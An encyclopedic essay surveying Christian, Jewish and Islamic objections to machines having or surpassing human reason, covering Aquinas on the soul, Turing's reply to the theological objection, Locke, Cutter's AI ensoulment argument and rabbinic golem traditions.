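# Religious objections to the possibility of surpassing human reason

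## What the objection says

Christian, Jewish and Muslim thinkers have taught for many centuries that human beings can reason because God gives each of them an immaterial soul. Some religious writers now argue from this teaching that engineers cannot build a machine that reasons or increase human reason itself. Many add that no machine will ever surpass human reason. These conclusions apply most directly to artificial intelligence (AI).

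A believer might put the objection this way. Parents give a child its body, and God gives the soul by which the child understands. An engineer has only matter to work with. He can build a machine that copies what people do when they think, and make it as fast as he likes, but he cannot give it a soul or add to the one God gave him.

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from two Vatican departments, calls human intelligence "God's gift fashioned for the assimilation of truth". An evangelical blogger went further in June 2026 with *Image and Artifact*, a draft confession of twenty-four articles that each pair an affirmation with a denial. The blogger argues that because God gives every soul directly, even to a child born in the ordinary way, nobody can produce a soul from circuitry. On this view, no gain in speed or scale can turn the imitation of thought into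 a thinking subject. The draft is one person's work and has no church's authority behind it. The post that introduced it, Theologia et Vita's *What Hath Silicon Valley to Do with Jerusalem?* (2026), calls the text tentative and asks readers to correct it from Scripture.

### The terms

In this literature, reason covers more than the ability to solve problems. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian whose account Catholic writers still use, held that people have a single power of understanding that works in two ways. Reason (in Latin, *ratio*) moves step by step from one judgement to the next, as a student does when working through a proof. Intellect (*intellectus*) grasps a truth directly, as when the student sees without proof that a whole is greater than its part. Reason depends on intellect, because a person who never saw that anything was true would have nothing to argue from.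 A believer can therefore watch a machine produce a flawless chain of inferences and still deny that it reasons, if nothing in it grasps what the steps are about.

The rational soul is the principle in a human being that makes this understanding and free choice possible. Aristotle and Aquinas used "soul" for whatever makes a body alive, so they held that plants and animals have souls too, but that only human beings have rational ones. Most people today picture the soul as an immaterial thing that lives inside the body and might leave it, a view philosophers call substance dualism. Aquinas's view, hylomorphism, treats the soul as the form of a living body, meaning what makes this matter a living human being.

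The objection doesn't require mind/body dualism, only the claim that understanding is something no bodily organ does by itself. In 1996 Pope John Paul II told the Pontifical Academy of Sciences that God immediately creates the spiritual soul, even if the body has an evolutionary origin. *Can Robots go to Heaven?* (Matalon, 2021), a master's thesis on AI in Christian ethics, calls this "classical mind/body dualism", but the label fits Catholic teaching badly. The Vatican note denies that the body is a shell around an immaterial core, though it still attributes the intellect's reach beyond the material world to the soul.

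The image of God (*imago Dei*) comes from the first chapter of Genesis, where God makes human beings in his own image and likeness. The text gives hardly any clue to what this likeness is. *Artificial Intelligence as a Testing Ground for Key Theological Questions* (Dorobantu, 2022) recounts that for many centuries theologians placed it in the intellect or in part of it, such as reason or language. Augustine found it in memory, intellect and will, according to *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?* (Lumbreras, 2022). The St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology's *Theology and Technology* distinguishes this "substantive" reading from a functional one, in which people reflect God's image by exercising dominion over the earth, and a relational one, in which the image lies in relationship.

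If the likeness is reason itself, then a machine with reason would seem to share it, and a believer has a strong motive to deny that any such machine could exist. If the likeness is an office or a relationship, a reasoning machine would not affect it. The objection can still be made on any of these readings, though. *Image and Artifact* denies both that an artifact can bear the image of God and that the image consists merely in intelligence.

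Naturalism is the view that everything about the mind, including reasoning, belongs to the natural world and needs no immaterial soul or special act of God. Naturalists hold that reasoning is something physical systems do, but they need not think that the brain resembles a computer or that anyone will ever build a thinking machine. Matalon concludes that on a physicalist or Darwinian view of human intelligence, AI beyond the human level is possible, though not necessarily inevitable.

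### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the objection runs:

1. Understanding is the act of an immaterial soul.
2. Only God gives such a soul.
3. What matter does not produce, nobody can produce or increase by rearranging matter.
4. Engineering only rearranges matter.
5. So engineering can neither make reason nor magnify it.

Believers seldom state that engineering only rearranges matter, and hardly anyone disputes it. The principle about what matter does not produce can be read in two ways. The strong reading is that rearranging things never yields anything of a new kind. That looks false, since many water molecules together are wet although no single molecule is. The weak reading is that if no arrangement of matter yields a thing, then rearranging matter will not yield it either. That is certainly true, but it is nearly a tautology. A careful defender therefore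 adopts the weak reading, and the argument then rests almost entirely on the opening premise, that no arrangement of matter could ever understand.

The words "or increase" add a separate assumption, because a thing can come from outside matter and still depend on matter for its exercise. The Vatican note itself says something like this when it states that the human spirit does not exercise its normal mode of knowledge without the body. If so, a better body or brain might let the same soul understand more. A believer could then accept the note's whole account of where the soul comes from and still doubt that technology cannot increase its understanding.

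The claim that only God gives such a soul also doesn't imply that no machine will have one. It would mean that engineers can't give a machine a soul, but God still could, as the computing pioneer Alan Turing pointed out in 1950.

### Three claims

Writers on both sides often run together three claims that the objection might support.

The possession claim is that no machine can have reason, however well it performs. A phone can translate a Japanese menu into usable English, but few people think it knows what soup is. Defenders of the claim say that every machine, including any built in the future, lacks understanding in the same way.

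The performance claim is that no machine can do better than people at the tasks people use reason for. A patient who insists that no program will ever read an X-ray as well as a good doctor makes this claim about one task.

The enhancement claim is that technology cannot raise human reason itself above its natural level. A student who drinks coffee before an exam stays alert for another two hours. Defenders of the claim say the coffee helps her use the mind she has without enlarging it, and that the same would be true of a memory drug or a brain implant.

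The numbered argument, if it is sound, establishes the possession claim and the enhancement claim but not the performance claim. For that, a believer also needs the premise that nothing can do reason's work well without having reason. Pocket calculators make this premise hard to defend, because they multiply better than any accountant and the believer would deny that they understand numbers. A defender of the performance claim therefore has to pick out tasks that require understanding and hope that no machine learns to do them. Matalon points out that theologians who base human uniqueness on something machines have so far failed to do will have to revise their position when a machine succeeds.

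Many believers hold one of the claims without the others. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, accepts the possession claim. He regards wisdom and moral reasoning as qualities of the soul that no probabilistic computation can yield. He also wants no one to develop AI that surpasses human faculties until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public consents, a demand that would have little point if machines could never outperform people. One reader commented below the essay that, even if humans have souls and machines lack them, nobody knows what exactly souls do, so we can't infer from this difference how capable a machine might become. The comment is fair, but it doesn't undermine Benanti's position, because he doesn't use the soul to set a limit on machine capability.

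Lumbreras combines the claims differently. She argues that present technology can mimic an inner life without having one, and compares it to a cockatoo that has learned to say "I missed you". But she allows that other technologies might have one, so she holds the possession claim only for today's machines. She accepts that machines routinely beat people at tasks that once seemed uniquely human. She also suggests that AI, properly used, could improve our rational capacity and so strengthen the image of God as Augustine understood it, which conflicts with the enhancement claim. A defender of that claim would answer that a tool extends what reason can reach without changing reason itself.

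*Image and Artifact* accepts the possession claim as doctrine and condemns the hope of transcending human limits by merging with machines, but it does not predict what engineering will accomplish. Got Questions, a popular evangelical website, goes further, stating that AI can never exceed the human mind.

The performance claim does not depend on religion. William Dembski, in *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, attacks the prospect of human-level AI and tells readers that the essay is not religious. A strict naturalist might also expect machines always to fall short because the engineering is too hard. Someone can also hold the enhancement claim on its own. A biologist, for example, might believe that machines may one day reason and that the human brain is already about as good as a brain of its kind can get.

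### Superintelligence and the forecasts

Religious writers most often have superintelligence in mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined it as an intellect that far outdoes the most gifted people in nearly every field, from creative work in science to wisdom and social skills. It could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can, because they are not intellects and perform far worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community. His later and better-known definition covers any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

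These definitions rest on a functional account of intelligence, which defines it by what a system can do, whatever the system is made of. A machine with no soul and no understanding would meet Bostrom's definition if it performed well enough. The possession claim therefore does not rule out superintelligence even if it is true, and only the performance claim contradicts Bostrom.

*Superintelligence May Be Smart, but it Will Never Be Divine*, an article on Christianity.com, asks which "domains" count toward superintelligence and doubts that developers care whether their system can use what God has revealed to respond to the problem of sin. The word "wisdom" raises the same difficulty. In *Image and Artifact*, wisdom begins with the fear of the Lord, so a machine that does not fear God cannot be wise, and no such machine could fully satisfy the 1998 definition. Bostrom would presumably count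 a system as wise if its counsel kept turning out well. The two sides can therefore agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent. Neither point is a reason to expect the machine to be less powerful.

The objection matters to forecasts because most of them assume that human reason is a natural product. Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, made this assumption openly. He argued that human-level intelligence is evidently possible because humans have it, and that one way to build it is to work out how the brain produces it and copy nature's solution. Passing the human level would then take little more than faster hardware. If computing speed doubled at least every two years, he reasoned, machines could think more than a hundred times faster than people within fourteen years of matching them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind,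 started from the same assumption in an interview that Versolexis transcribed, where he called the brain the only existence proof that general intelligence is possible.

Estimates of the computing power needed to match human thought also assume that the brain does all of the thinking. In 1998 Bostrom multiplied the brain's roughly hundred billion neurons by five thousand connections each, a hundred signals a second along each connection and five bits a signal. This gave him an upper figure of about a hundred thousand trillion operations a second. He also cited a figure a thousand times lower, which the roboticist Hans Moravec had reached by scaling up from the retina. A believer who accepts the numbered argument will say that both estimates leave out the soul, which makes thought what it is, and that the existence proof shows general intelligence only in a creature with a brain and a soul.

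The objection counts against the inference from "brains do it" to "we can build it". It counts far less against forecasts that extrapolate from what AI systems already do, because those forecasts assume nothing about how people think. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) allowed that an approach quite unlike the brain might reach general intelligence first.

In the same essay he wrote that "Brains can be enhanced", and gave as examples schooling, infant nutrition, drugs for memory and concentration, genetic engineering, and aids such as notepads and spreadsheets. Hardly any believer objects to notepads or good nutrition. The enhancement claim has force only against the rest of the list, and only if its defender can explain why a drug or an altered gene would do something to reason that a good school does not.

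### The arguments behind the premises

The five steps involve several separate disputes. Turing's reply raises the question of whether God could give reason to a machine that engineers had built. Jewish and Islamic traditions have their own accounts of who can confer reason, including the legend of the golem, a clay man brought to life by sacred letters. Philosophers in Aquinas's line argue that understanding grasps universal natures, and that no physical process could do this. Other believers argue that a maker cannot make something greater than itself. Naturalists point to evolution and to the dependence of thought on the brain, and religious thinkers reply that the natural history of the body does not account for reason. Some theologians hold that reason can rise above its natural level only by grace, God's free help. Others, as in the Vatican note, doubt that human and machine intelligence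 are the same sort of thing. If they are not, "surpassing" would have no clear meaning. What AI systems have achieved bears directly on the performance claim, but people still argue over whether it bears on possession.

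## Whether God could give reason to a machine

Believers who say that only God gives a rational soul usually rely, knowingly or not, on an argument from Aquinas. *The Initial Production of Man with respect to His Soul*, question 90 in the first part of his *Summa Theologiae*, asks how the first human being came to have a soul. Aquinas denies that the soul is a piece of God, because a human soul sometimes has only the potential to understand and learns from the things around it, whereas God lacks no knowledge and learns from nothing outside himself. He concludes that God must have made the soul, and then asks what God made it from.

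The answer depends on how forms exist. Whiteness exists only as the whiteness of something, such as a wall, so a painter who whitens the wall doesn't have to make whiteness separately. Aquinas thinks most forms are like this, including the souls of animals, which come into being when the whole animal does. He thinks the rational soul is an exception because it can exist on its own, so it has to be made separately. Nobody could make it from bodily matter, since the result would be a body, and he also rules out spiritual matter, so he concludes that it must be made from nothing. Only God can do that, because every other agent, even an angel, works by changing something that already exists.

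The argument depends on this exception, which Aquinas bases on the claim that the body takes no part in understanding. He has a separate proof of that claim. Someone who rejects the proof has no reason, on Aquinas's terms, to think that a soul needs God's direct act any more than whiteness does.

Aquinas also explains what parents contribute, in *Whether the intellectual soul is produced from the semen?*, an article in question 118 of the same work. He holds that a power residing in matter cannot produce an immaterial effect, so parents cannot produce a rational soul. They instead "dispose" the matter, which means making it ready to receive one. The embryo first has a soul that only lets it feed and grow, and then one that also lets it sense. Finally, God creates a rational soul, which replaces the earlier one and takes over its functions. Aquinas says parents still beget a child of their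 own kind, because they prepare the matter for that kind of form.

He considers the objection that God would then be cooperating with adulterers whenever they conceive a child. He answers that God cooperates in what is natural in the act, which is good, and not in the lust. By the same reasoning, a believer who thinks it impious to try to build a thinking machine cannot infer from the impiety alone that God would refuse to give it a soul.

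The same division of labour allowed Catholics to consider evolution. In the encyclical *Humani Generis*, Pius XII (1950) permitted experts to research and discuss whether the human body came from "pre-existent and living matter", while insisting that "souls are immediately created by God". He told them to weigh the reasons on both sides and criticised those who treated the body's evolution as already proved. He was not thinking of computers, and he spoke only of living matter, a restriction that becomes important later in the argument.

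### Turing's reply

Two months after the encyclical, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) brought computers into this dispute. Turing proposed to replace the question whether machines can think with the question whether a computer could pass for a person in a typed conversation. The first objection he considered, which he called theological, was that people think by means of an immortal soul that God gives only to human beings, so neither animals nor machines can think.

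Turing accepted no part of this but tried to answer it in theological terms. He said he would have found the argument more convincing if it had classed animals with people, because he saw a greater difference between living and lifeless things than between people and other animals. He also tried to show that the objector's dividing line was arbitrary by asking what Christians make of the view, which he attributed to Muslims, that women have no souls. This was a poor example, because Islam does not teach that.

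Turing's main reply concerns God's omnipotence. Believers admit that God cannot make one equal to two, but Turing thought they should accept that God is free to give an elephant a soul. God would presumably do so only together with a mutation that gave the elephant a better brain, one able to "minister to the needs of this soul". An argument of the same form applies to machines. People may find it harder to "swallow" in that case, but in his view this means only that they think God less likely to find the circumstances suitable. The rest of his paper discusses those circumstances, that is, what a machine might be able to do.

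He added that engineers would not be usurping God's power to create souls, any more than parents are when they have children. In both cases, he wrote, people are "instruments of His will providing mansions for the souls that He creates".

This is close to Aquinas's account of parents, who prepare the matter and leave the soul to God, though Turing shows no sign of knowing that. He mentions Aquinas only once, in a footnote citing Bertrand Russell, who reports Aquinas as saying that God cannot make a man without a soul. Turing suggests that this may not be a real limit on God's power, and may simply follow from the soul being indestructible. Aquinas instead reasoned that a soul is part of what it is to be a man, so a man without one is a contradiction, like a triangle with four sides. A believer might argue that a machine with a soul is also a contradiction, which Turing doesn't consider.

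Turing did not put much weight on any of this. He called it "mere speculation" and recalled that Galileo's opponents had quoted Joshua and the Psalms against the motion of the Earth. He also suspected that the objection is popular because people want to feel superior to the rest of creation. He may well be right, but that would not make the objection unsound.

As Turing worded it, the objection concludes that no machine can think because God has not given machines souls. This doesn't follow if an omnipotent God could still give a machine a soul. A believer can respond in two ways. One is to say that God could do so but never will, which requires some knowledge of God's intentions. The other is to say that a machine with a soul is impossible in the same way that one equalling two is impossible, so not making one is no restriction on God.

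Turing's critics include people who think machines might one day be persons. Bjork, a computer scientist at Gordon College, a Christian college in Massachusetts, remarks in *Artificial Intelligence and the Soul* (2008) that Turing's reply would probably not convince anyone who holds the view of the soul behind the objection. Selmer Bringsjord, who directs an AI laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, defends the objection itself in *God, souls, and Turing* (2010). He disputes the received view that it is about as weak as an objection can be, and concludes that Turing's reply fails. Even if the reply does fail, the objection's defenders would still need to show that its premises are true.

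### Whether matter itself could think

Philosophers debated whether God could make matter think long before there were computers. In his *Essay concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke wrote that we may never know whether a merely material being thinks. Our ideas alone cannot show us whether God gave "some Systems of Matter fitly disposed" the power to think or joined an immaterial thinking substance to them. Locke found it about as easy to conceive that God could "superadd to Matter a Faculty of Thinking" as that he could add a second substance with that faculty.

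*Locke and His Critics on the Possibility of Material Minds* (Duncan, 2023) reports that Locke thought it "in the highest degree probable" that what thinks in us is immaterial, and that he denied God could be material. But he seems to have been a materialist about animals. He told a critic that God had superadded sense to their matter, which would otherwise have been "dull dead earth".

Scholars disagree about what superadding involves. According to one reading that Duncan describes, God rearranges the small parts of a body, and the new structure produces thought. Duncan himself thinks that for Locke no bodily structure is perfect enough to cause thought, so God's will always has to be part of the explanation. If the right structure is enough to produce thought, an engineer who discovered it could copy it, and God would give reason only in the sense that he gives magnetism. If God's will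 is always needed, an exact copy of a brain might not think.

Edward Stillingfleet, the Bishop of Worcester, replied to Locke in 1697 that matter cannot think as long as God leaves the essential properties of things as they are. He argued that saying God cannot do the impossible does not limit God's power. He compared Locke's proposal to the Catholic doctrine of transubstantiation, which he, as an Anglican, thought equally impossible. He also accused Locke of inconsistency, because Locke's proof that God is immaterial relied on the general idea of matter, not on anything peculiar to God, and so should also show that every thinking thing is immaterial. This is a good objection, since Locke seems to need some further distinction to keep both the proof and the possibility of thinking matter.

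Stillingfleet's argument would not work against Turing. Stillingfleet denied that matter could think, but Turing's proposal doesn't require it to, because God gives the machine a soul, as Stillingfleet believed God had given one to every human being. To deny that such a machine could think, Stillingfleet would have needed a reason why only flesh can have a soul.

### Whether God would do it

The philosopher Brian Cutter of the University of Notre Dame argues in *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis* that we should have "at least a middling credence", meaning more than 0.25 or so, that some future AI systems will have immaterial souls. His estimate is conditional on human beings having immaterial souls and on engineers eventually building artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that matches or beats people on every behavioural test of intelligence. He also assumes that the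 system's internal organisation resembles a human brain's in some abstract way.

A reader who gave each condition an even chance, and treated them as independent, would get a probability of only about one in sixteen from this argument. Cutter also thinks that nobody should be confident that machines will have souls.

Cutter starts by noting that even believers who hold that God creates each soul directly are sure that the next human fetus will get one. So there must be some physical condition under which God can be counted on to give a soul, allowing for exceptions, and Cutter asks what it is. This improves on Turing, who asked only whether God was free to give a machine a soul, since God might be free to do so and never do it. If a machine could meet Cutter's condition, God could be expected to give it a soul.

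One of his two arguments begins with imaginary aliens made of green goo, who have a language, art, governments and nervous systems that process information roughly as ours do. If we have souls, we would not dismiss the idea that the aliens have them too. An AI that resembled us as closely would also differ from us in what it was made of. Anyone who would grant souls to the aliens but not to the AI has to name a property that a thing needs in order to receive a soul, and that the aliens have but the AI lacks. That property can't be carbon chemistry, which the aliens lack, or intelligent behaviour, which the AI has. The remaining candidates are being alive, having a natural origin, or having a body in which events sometimes escape physical law because a soul is acting on it.

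Cutter thinks this last difference begs the question. No one has observed a neuron violating the laws of physics, so people who believe that souls move brains believe it because they already think that people have souls. He suggests a test in which engineers run one program on two computers in identical states, with identical inputs, and compare the results. If souls bring a kind of free will that physical conditions do not determine, then different outputs would be evidence of a soul. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the machines have souls, is certain that soulless machines will agree, and gives ensouled ones an even chance of disagreeing. Matching outputs would lower her estimate to one third, while a mismatch would raise it to certainty. In practice she would have to rule out ordinary explanations for a mismatch. Chatbots, for example, often answer the same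 question differently because their programmers have them pick words partly at random.

Cutter also argues that a physical system gets a soul whenever it is fit to receive one. A rock is unfit because its internal states hardly reflect its surroundings, so they could not supply a soul's senses with information, and nothing it does could express a thought. A human body can do both, and its brain also stores memories and works as a sort of scratch pad for the soul's reasoning. These are all matters of organisation and behaviour, so a machine with the same organisation would be just as fit. Turing had the same idea when he suggested that God would give an elephant a soul only along with a better brain.

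Cutter himself raises some doubts about the argument. Digital computers are built to behave predictably, so if free choice requires indeterminism, a soul could act freely through a computer only by working against its design. He answers that such a soul might have a kind of agency that does not need indeterminism, and that future computers may be less predictable. Another worry comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined the people of China imitating a brain by radio. If organisation is enough for a system to get a soul, the population would seem to get one of its own. Cutter isn't sure that this is unacceptable, and offers to exclude systems whose parts already have souls.

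A religious critic may complain that the argument assumes God gives a soul wherever one could be put to use. A believer may think that God gives souls for purposes of his own, such as having creatures who can know and love him, and that suitable hardware does not oblige him to give one. But a critic who says this no longer claims to know whether God will give souls to machines, and the objection depends on that knowledge.

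Cutter also asks whether a superintelligent machine might have a higher grade of soul than ours, with powers that are to reason what reason is to sensation. He doesn't argue that it would. But if God gave a machine such a soul, the machine would surpass human reason in the fullest sense, and the premise that only God gives souls would still be true.

### The artifact argument

Followers of Aquinas can give an answer that dualists cannot, because as hylomorphists they hold that the soul is the body's form. If soul and body were instead two things that God connects, it would be natural to ask what else he might connect a soul to. Aquinas concludes in question 90 that God created the first soul in its body, because the soul is part of human nature and lacks its natural perfection apart from the body. Asking whether God could put a soul of this kind into a computer is then a little like asking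 whether he could put the shape of a sphere into a cube, since he could do so only by turning the cube into a sphere.

According to this argument, a rational soul is the form of a single living thing and accounts for its feeding, growth and sensation as well as its understanding. A machine is an artifact that builders put together from outside, for their own purposes, out of parts that already existed. It has no single living form, so there is nothing in it for a soul to be the form of. If this is right, Turing's appeal to omnipotence fails by his own standard, since he agreed that God cannot make one equal to two.

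On this account, the elephant is an easier case than the computer because it is already a single living thing. God could replace its form with a rational one, much as Aquinas thinks God does in a human embryo. Aquinas holds that a greater perfection makes a new species, so he would presumably say that the result was no longer an elephant, even if it still looked like one.

Cutter raises several objections to the argument. If scientists assembled a human embryo molecule by molecule and brought it to term, the child would very plausibly have a soul, so being made on purpose doesn't rule out having one. Hylomorphists can answer that the embryo is not really an artifact, since it is a single living thing even though it began in a laboratory. Cutter replies that, in that case, we cannot assume a future AI will be an artifact either. Cutter also argues that a thing made for someone's purpose can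 still have a natural purpose. If scientists grew a dog in the laboratory only because they liked floppy ears, its ears would still be for hearing.

He also asks how we could tell a single substance from a mere collection. Presumably we would look at whether a thing's parts work together towards goals, and whether it develops in response to its surroundings, maintains itself and reproduces. Future AI systems may do all of this in some fashion, for example by copying their code with small changes or by expanding onto new hardware. If a hylomorphist insists that any matter joined to such a soul would thereby count as alive, nobody can be confident that AI systems will never be alive.

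The embryo example seems decisive against any version of the argument that relies on a thing's origin, but it is much weaker against a version that relies on what the thing is. An embryo builds its own organs and keeps itself alive, and nobody has to decide where its body ends. With present AI systems, it is hard even to say which matter would be the body. A chatbot may answer thousands of people at once from several buildings, on chips that run other programs a moment later. Cutter mentions this kind of copying and moving as a puzzle about identity that would arise if machines had souls, but a hylomorphist can treat it as evidence that there is nothing there to have a soul. That evidence would be weaker for a robot that ran on its own hardware and repaired itself.

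Even if the artifact argument succeeds, God might turn something engineers had built into a living, reasoning creature. A hylomorphist would say that it had stopped being a machine. The engineers would still have provided what Turing called a mansion for the soul, and other people would be dealing with a reasoning creature that had begun as an artifact.

### Doing without the premise

Some Christians think that the whole dispute rests on a mistake about Scripture. Aquinas supports God's direct creation of the soul with Genesis 2:7, where God breathes the breath of life into the man he formed from dust. Bjork argues that the verse doesn't describe God giving the man a separate soul. It says that God made the man, not just his body, from dust. The animals that drown in the flood have the same "breath of life". The man becomes a living soul rather than receiving one, and the Hebrew phrase for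 "living soul" refers to animals everywhere else in the first two chapters of Genesis.

Bjork suggests instead that personhood, which he defines by the capacity for a first-person perspective, emerges from the interaction of neurons in the brain. If it does, he sees no theological reason in principle why it could not emerge from a sufficiently complex machine. Christian theology therefore does not depend on the claim that technology can go only so far. Whether anyone will build such a machine is a separate question, and in 2008 he advised against grand predictions.

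He has two arguments against the view that God creates each soul separately. First, if people are born with sinful tendencies, then God either makes souls that already have them or puts pure souls into bodies that will corrupt them. Second, identical twins begin as one embryo, so either the embryo had two souls or its one soul divided. The second argument troubles people who think the soul arrives at conception, but it is weaker against Aquinas, who thinks the soul arrives at the end of the process that forms the body, when there would already be two bodies to receive two souls.

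Bjork points out that reason may be necessary but not sufficient for being made in God's image. A reasoning machine would then not automatically be an image of God. He also thinks human worth comes from God's purpose for people and not from what they are made of, so such a machine would not threaten it. Dembski, a Christian whom Bjork quotes, felt less secure, writing in 1991 that "my theology would crumble with the advent of intelligent machines".

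This way out is available to many Protestants, who can point to how little the Bible says on the subject. Augustine himself never settled how souls originate, as Bjork notes. Catholics cannot easily take it, because Pius XII taught that their faith obliges them to hold that God creates souls directly. A Catholic who wants to leave room for reasoning machines has to suppose, as Turing suggested, that God might create a soul for one.

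### What the premise proves

If only God gives a rational soul, engineers cannot give one by their own power. Parents cannot either, yet their children reason. A believer therefore needs a further premise to conclude that a machine cannot have a rational soul.

He might add that God will never choose to do it. Scripture doesn't discuss the case, so he would probably appeal to experience, since every creature we know to have a rational soul is a living human being. Cutter observes that this reasoning would count equally against the aliens, who are not human either. Or he might add that God cannot do it. That claim requires the artifact argument, Aquinas's account of form, and the judgement that nothing engineers build could ever be one living thing. The popular picture of the soul as an immaterial occupant of the body doesn't support it, because the more separate the soul is from the body,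 the less reason there is to think that only one kind of body could house it.

With either addition, he also needs to claim that reasoning requires a soul. If Locke was right that God might have let matter think, or if naturalists are right that matter thinks without special help, a machine with no soul could have reason.

The premise does not support the performance claim. Turing guessed that people who accept the theological objection would not be interested in any test of whether a machine thinks. He was probably right, since they would believe a soulless machine lacked reason even if it passed every test.

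## Jewish and Islamic accounts of who can confer reason

Many centuries before Turing, rabbis and Muslim philosophers asked what a maker can give to the thing he makes. The central Jewish text is a few lines in the Babylonian Talmud, a record of rabbinic debate completed around the sixth century. On page 65b of the tractate Sanhedrin, the fourth-century rabbi Rava teaches that the righteous could create a world if they wished, and quotes Isaiah on the sins that separate people from God. In the story that follows, Rava makes a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him and gets no answer. As translated in the Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), Zeira says, "You were created by one of our colleagues," and tells him, "Return to your dust!"

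Later writers called such a creature a golem, from a Hebrew word for something unformed. Nobody in the Talmud explains why Rava's man was silent, and commentators who sought a reason had to decide what a human maker can give a creature.

### Why the golem could not speak

Most of them thought that the man lacked a rational soul, because they took speech to be its outward sign. *Religion and the Robot* (Rosenfeld, 1966) traces this link to the verse in Genesis where Adam becomes a living soul, which the ancient Aramaic translators rendered as "a speaking spirit". Jewish writers also divided the world into minerals, plants, animals and people, which they called silent things, growing things, living things and speakers. They knew that parrots talk, and the eleventh-century commentator Rashi explained Adam's special gift as intelligence together with speech.

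On this basis many authorities firmly denied that a person could give an artificial creature speech or a higher soul. The Maharsha, a commentator of the early seventeenth century, wrote that Rava could not create the power of the soul, which is speech. Naftali Herz wrote in a prayer book of 1560 that a person can know how to make a new creature, but only God can make it speak. This is according to the translation on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts. The kabbalist Joseph Ashkenazi, as quoted in Sefaria's *Middle Age Golem*, taught that a maker can give a golem the living soul that animals have, but not the higher soul, which comes from God's own speech. The Maharal of Prague, a sixteenth-century rabbi, thought that a man could no more make his equal than God could make another God.

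Ashkenazi's division resembles Aquinas's distinction between animal souls, which arise with the body, and the human soul, which God creates directly. But Ashkenazi gave people more creative power, because he thought they could make something alive by reciting the right combinations of letters.

Other authorities did not think the limit was fixed. The Yad Ramah, a medieval commentary, attributes the golem's silence to a lack of help from above on that occasion, and Rosenfeld points out that this wording leaves room for someone else to succeed. *The Bahir*, an early work of Kabbalah, says that if not for sin, the golem would have answered Zeira from its soul. It then asks whether a man has a soul to put into such a creature, and says that he does.

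In a few medieval texts, someone succeeds in making a man. In *Golems and God*, Idel translates a story he dates to between the eighth and eleventh centuries, in which the prophet Jeremiah and his son Ben Sira study the *Book of Creation* together for three years. A man appears before them with the words "the Lord God is truth" on his forehead and a knife in his hand. He scrapes one letter off the Hebrew word for "truth", which turns it into the word for "dead". When Jeremiah asks why, the man tells him about a master builder whose customers deserted him once others had learned his trade. People will desert God in the same way, he says, if they see that Jeremiah can make a man. The man then explains how to unmake him, and they do so.

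The golem in this story reasons better than the scholars who made him. Isaac of Acre, a kabbalist writing around 1300, took the story seriously and reconciled it with the Talmud. He held that most people who know the technique can bring down only an animal soul, as Rava did, but that a very few, like Jeremiah and Ben Sira, had perfected their souls enough to bring down an intelligent one that could speak. Idel notes that the soul these two drew down came from so high in the divine realm that their golem had a spiritual capacity that ordinary people are not born with.

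Isaac's view contradicts the claim that no human act can result in a made thing with reason. But it gives engineers little encouragement, because in his account the soul still comes from God's realm and the maker reaches it through holiness, which better components could not replace. His view does not challenge the premises that matter alone never yields reason and that reason comes from God.

Idel also disputes the common idea that Jewish tradition condemned golem-making as rivalry with God. He thinks the warning in the Jeremiah story came from outside the tradition, probably from an Arabic source, and that many kabbalists ignored it or left it out. They saw making a golem as a way of imitating God, or as evidence of the maker's closeness to him. Religious critics of AI who invoke the golem as a warning against pride mostly draw on later legends, in which the creature grows and runs wild.

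The mainstream view supports the possession claim, but it came with a test that anyone could carry out. Zeira talked to the creature and drew his conclusion from its silence. A Talmud column in The Jewish Link (2025) jokes that the golem did not respond because Rava had not built a large language model into it. With one, it could have answered Zeira fluently. Someone who holds that speech is the visible mark of the soul must now either grant that chatbots may have souls or say that their speech isn't the kind that counts. Rashi's pairing of speech with intelligence makes the second answer defensible, since a parrot's words never counted either. But anyone who gives that answer can no longer use conversation, Zeira's only test, to tell who has a soul. Insofar as the old view predicted that no made thing would ever hold a conversation, it was a performance claim, and it has failed.

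### From clay to computers

Gershom Scholem, the historian who founded the modern study of Jewish mysticism, linked the golem to computers in 1965. When the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel, built a successor to the country's first computer, he suggested naming it Golem Aleph, or Golem No. 1. According to the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot*, Chaim Pekeris, who led the project, agreed on condition that Scholem come to the dedication and explain the name.

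Scholem compared the computer with the golem of popular legend, which the Maharal supposedly made to protect the Jews of Prague. Idel finds no historical reason for connecting the Maharal with a golem, and the legend fits oddly with the Maharal's view that no one could make his own equal. Scholem mainly compared how the two creations worked. The old golem used combinations of the twenty-two Hebrew letters and the new one used combinations of 0 and 1, a simplification he thought the old kabbalists would have welcomed. He doubted that the golem of Prague could correct its mistakes, whereas the computer seemed able to learn. He also warned, in a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *What we can learn about AI from Jewish myth*, that such a creature may have "a dangerous tendency to outgrow" its maker's control. He ended by telling the computer and its creator to "develop peacefully and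 don't destroy the world".

Scholem's speech was partly a joke, and he did not say whether the computer could think. He spoke about power and control, which a machine could have without a soul. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Scholem named as one of the modern golem's spiritual fathers, had published *God and Golem, Inc.* the year before.

A year later, Rosenfeld, an ordained Orthodox rabbi and a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, asked whether Jewish law would count a robot as human if it could pass Turing's conversation test however long the questioning went on and then asked to convert to Judaism. He considered human form, intelligence and human parentage as possible requirements, and looked for rulings on each.

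In Jewish law, anyone born to human parents is human, regardless of form or intelligence. Around 1800, Rabbi Eleazar Fleckeles of Prague ruled that killing a baby born with a grossly abnormal face would be murder, although a line in the Mishnah, the law code on which the Talmud comments, denies that a birth without human form is a child. In the seventeenth century, Jacob Hagiz doubted whether killing someone with no understanding was punishable as murder, but later authorities rejected his doubt. Rosenfeld then asked whether something without human parents could also be human.

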